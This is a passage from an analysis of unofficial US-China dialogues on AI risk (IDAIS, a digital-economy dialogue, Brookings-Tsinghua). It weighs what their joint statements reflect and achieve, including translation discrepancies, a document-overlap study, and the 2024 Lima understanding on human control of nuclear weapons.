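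Even signers of the same statement may have agreed to different texts, because IDAIS publishes in two languages. In the English version of the Oxford statement, the signers believe that AI "may pose" an existential risk in the coming decades, while in the Chinese version they believe that it will. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (Tsinghua University, 2026) includes the London text in both languages. The English version puts trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the official Chinese translation puts hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives at stake. These differences are more likely to be translation errors than secret compromises, but they were still published, which suggests that few signers compared the two versions closely.

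### Two other dialogues

The digital-economy dialogue has a wider agenda. The National Committee, an American organisation, runs it with the China-U.S. Green Fund, whose chairman led the Chinese delegation in October 2025. The former officials, academics and industry representatives spoke off the record, but the Americans then conceded in print that China's rare-earth controls affected their chip and defence industries, and the Chinese conceded that the controls could reduce China's market share.

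On AI, the group recommended that neither country attack the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure with cyberweapons, and that leading laboratories and safety experts from both countries discuss how people might lose control of AI. The participants also noted that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and does not match what Americans mean by "AI security". Perhaps partly for this reason, they thought it more realistic for the two countries to make their testing methods compatible than to adopt the same standards. Readers learn more about what each side thinks from this openly stated disagreement than they would have from a call for "AI safety".

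The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has generally not issued joint statements after its rounds, although its members have worked on a glossary. One reason for the lack of statements may be that a signed text would weaken deniability, which R. David Edelman emphasised in Brookings' podcast.

| Meeting | Participants | Duration | Privacy | Shared task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Oxford, 2023 | 19 signers, mostly scientists | Not announced | Closed talks, public names | Drafting | Call for registration, audits and shutdown |
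| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | About 25 signers, including company executives | 2 days | Closed talks, public names | Drafting | Five red lines |
| IDAIS, Venice, 2024 | Just over 30 signers, including a former Irish president | 3 days | Closed talks, public names | Drafting | Plan for institutions and safety cases |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, 2025 | 32 signers | 4 days | Closed talks, public names | Drafting | Statement on deception |
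| IDAIS, London, 2026 | Scientists and governance experts | 3 days | Closed talks, public names | Drafting | Statement on cyber and biological misuse |
| Digital economy, eighth round, 2025 | Former officials, academics and industry | 4 days | Off the record, public names | Drafting | Consensus agreement |
| Brookings–Tsinghua, since 2019 | 30 to 40 people at recent rounds, including former officials | 14 rounds by June 2026 | Closed talks, some public interviews | Glossary and crisis exercises | Usually no joint statement |

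The six meetings that produced a statement were short, and drafting it was the participants' main shared task. The dialogue that usually produces none has lasted the longest, and its participants have done the most other work together. A joint statement therefore doesn't require a long dialogue or technical cooperation. The simplest explanation is that organisers who set out to publish a statement usually get one, because they choose the guests and can soften the text until enough people will sign.

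The table can't establish that explanation, though. The five IDAIS meetings share organisers and many participants, so the table contains only three separate cases. Suppose a feature such as the presence of company executives has no effect and is equally likely to be present or absent in each series. It would still have a one-in-four chance of separating the two series that publish statements from the one that doesn't. With five such features, the chance that at least one separates them is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The table may also omit failures, because organisers whose guests could not agree on a text would have little reason to announce the failure.

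### Whether existing documents predict agreement

Participants may be able to sign a joint statement on points their countries already agree on, whatever happens at the meeting. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for such agreement in 44 government and company documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. They read each document line by line in its original language and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each concerned. Two of them then independently judged how much the countries overlapped on each topic and resolved their differences by discussion.

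| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little openness to users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting many groups |
| Moderate | Fragile systems; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Audits; registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot projects |

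The overlap between the Chinese and American documents is a poor guide to the content of the IDAIS statements. The statements are mostly about weapons and loss of control, whereas the documents overlap mostly on reliability and openness to users. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in the Chinese documents, and much more in the American ones, about AI systems that copy themselves or escape oversight. The Oxford signers also asked developers to share comprehensive risk assessments with governments, a policy on which the two countries' documents overlapped only weakly. The choice of participants explains the statements better, because the organisers invited scientists with a particular interest in extreme risks. Several of the best known had publicly expressed the same concerns before their first meeting.

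For groups closer to industry and government, the documents may be a better guide to what they will recommend. The digital-economy delegates recommended cooperation on testing methods and a larger role for companies, and the documents overlapped at least moderately on both. They also recommended a dialogue on loss of control, which a reader of the documents would not have expected. But this is a single case, and others might match the recommendations to the categories differently.

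The study has other limits. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before Chinese regulators wrote more about loss of control. Saad Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. That could lead him to overestimate the overlap, though the results are not very favorable to IDAIS.

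The public statements that Wasil and Durgin collected come closer to predicting what IDAIS participants would sign. People in both countries worried about AI systems that improve themselves rapidly or escape human control, although Chinese standards also treated content that challenged socialism or the state as a security risk. But the collection consisted of statements of concern, including the first two from IDAIS, so it was almost certain to overlap with IDAIS.

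### What signing does for the people who sign

Signing a joint statement may change what people do later, even if it changes nobody's mind. Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. In May, Zhipu joined the safety commitments that companies made at an AI summit in Seoul, although China's government did not join the intergovernmental statement there. Zhang may have found it awkward to refuse after signing in Beijing, or Zhipu may already have been more interested in safety than its rivals. A harder test would be whether the companies whose executives signed in Beijing later spent a third of their research budgets on safety.

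A signature also shows what someone is willing to say openly, which can matter more to the other side than a private remark. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank linked to the industry ministry. The benchmark treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, like gambling and pornography, rather than as a weapon that AI might help someone build. In Shanghai in July 2025, the director of the academy's AI institute and one of its senior staff signed a statement about AI systems that resist human control. Americans could reasonably conclude that people close to a Chinese ministry felt safe expressing that concern, but not that the ministry shared it or that the two signers had ever thought otherwise.

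Diplomats can learn about the other country without a joint statement. Former officials who spoke to Chow for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) valued official AI talks for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

Joint statements also make it safer for others to endorse the same ideas. A professor in Beijing who proposes red lines alone may look eccentric or too close to the Americans. After March 2024, the same professor could point out that a former vice foreign minister and three Turing Award winners had signed a statement supporting them. In October 2025, the digital-economy group recommended that both countries promote AI red lines through the United Nations. The IDAIS statements may have given its members confidence, but by then the phrase "red lines" was common enough that they could have picked it up elsewhere.

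Despite these benefits, drafting a statement leaves less time for changing minds. In Beijing, the participants had one day to share their research, discuss regulation and agree on a text. Scientists who expect to sign a statement later that day have some reason to keep their doubts to themselves. Once they sign, they also have a public position, which they may later feel obliged to defend against new evidence. Organisers who want both a statement and an honest discussion could hold the discussion first and draft the text some weeks later.

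### The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons

Siddiqui and colleagues attribute Biden and Xi's Lima understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to the talks between the two presidents. It is the most important official result that people might credit to unofficial dialogue.

The main reason to think Track II contributed is the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which had taken up AI and nuclear weapons years before Lima. Some of its members had easy access to officials, so at least some of their discussions probably reached the people who worked on the understanding.

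The timing adds little evidence that the group influenced the presidents' agreement. The group met a month before the presidents did, but its rounds that year were only about four months apart, so almost any agreement would have come soon after one of them.

IDAIS is a less likely source. Its participants had published three statements by then, and none mentions control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The Beijing red line on weapons of mass destruction is about helping people design them.

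There was also an official route to the understanding. The United States had committed itself to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. American officials therefore did not need to get the idea from an unofficial dialogue. If Track II made a difference, it was probably by helping to persuade Chinese officials that the American request was not a trap.

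There is no published Chinese account of this. Edelman did not mention the understanding when he defended Track II in the podcast, though it would have been an obvious example. He may have been protecting the governments' deniability, or he may not have thought the dialogue deserved the credit. It is plausible that unofficial talks made the subject familiar to both governments, but there is almost no direct evidence that they produced the understanding.
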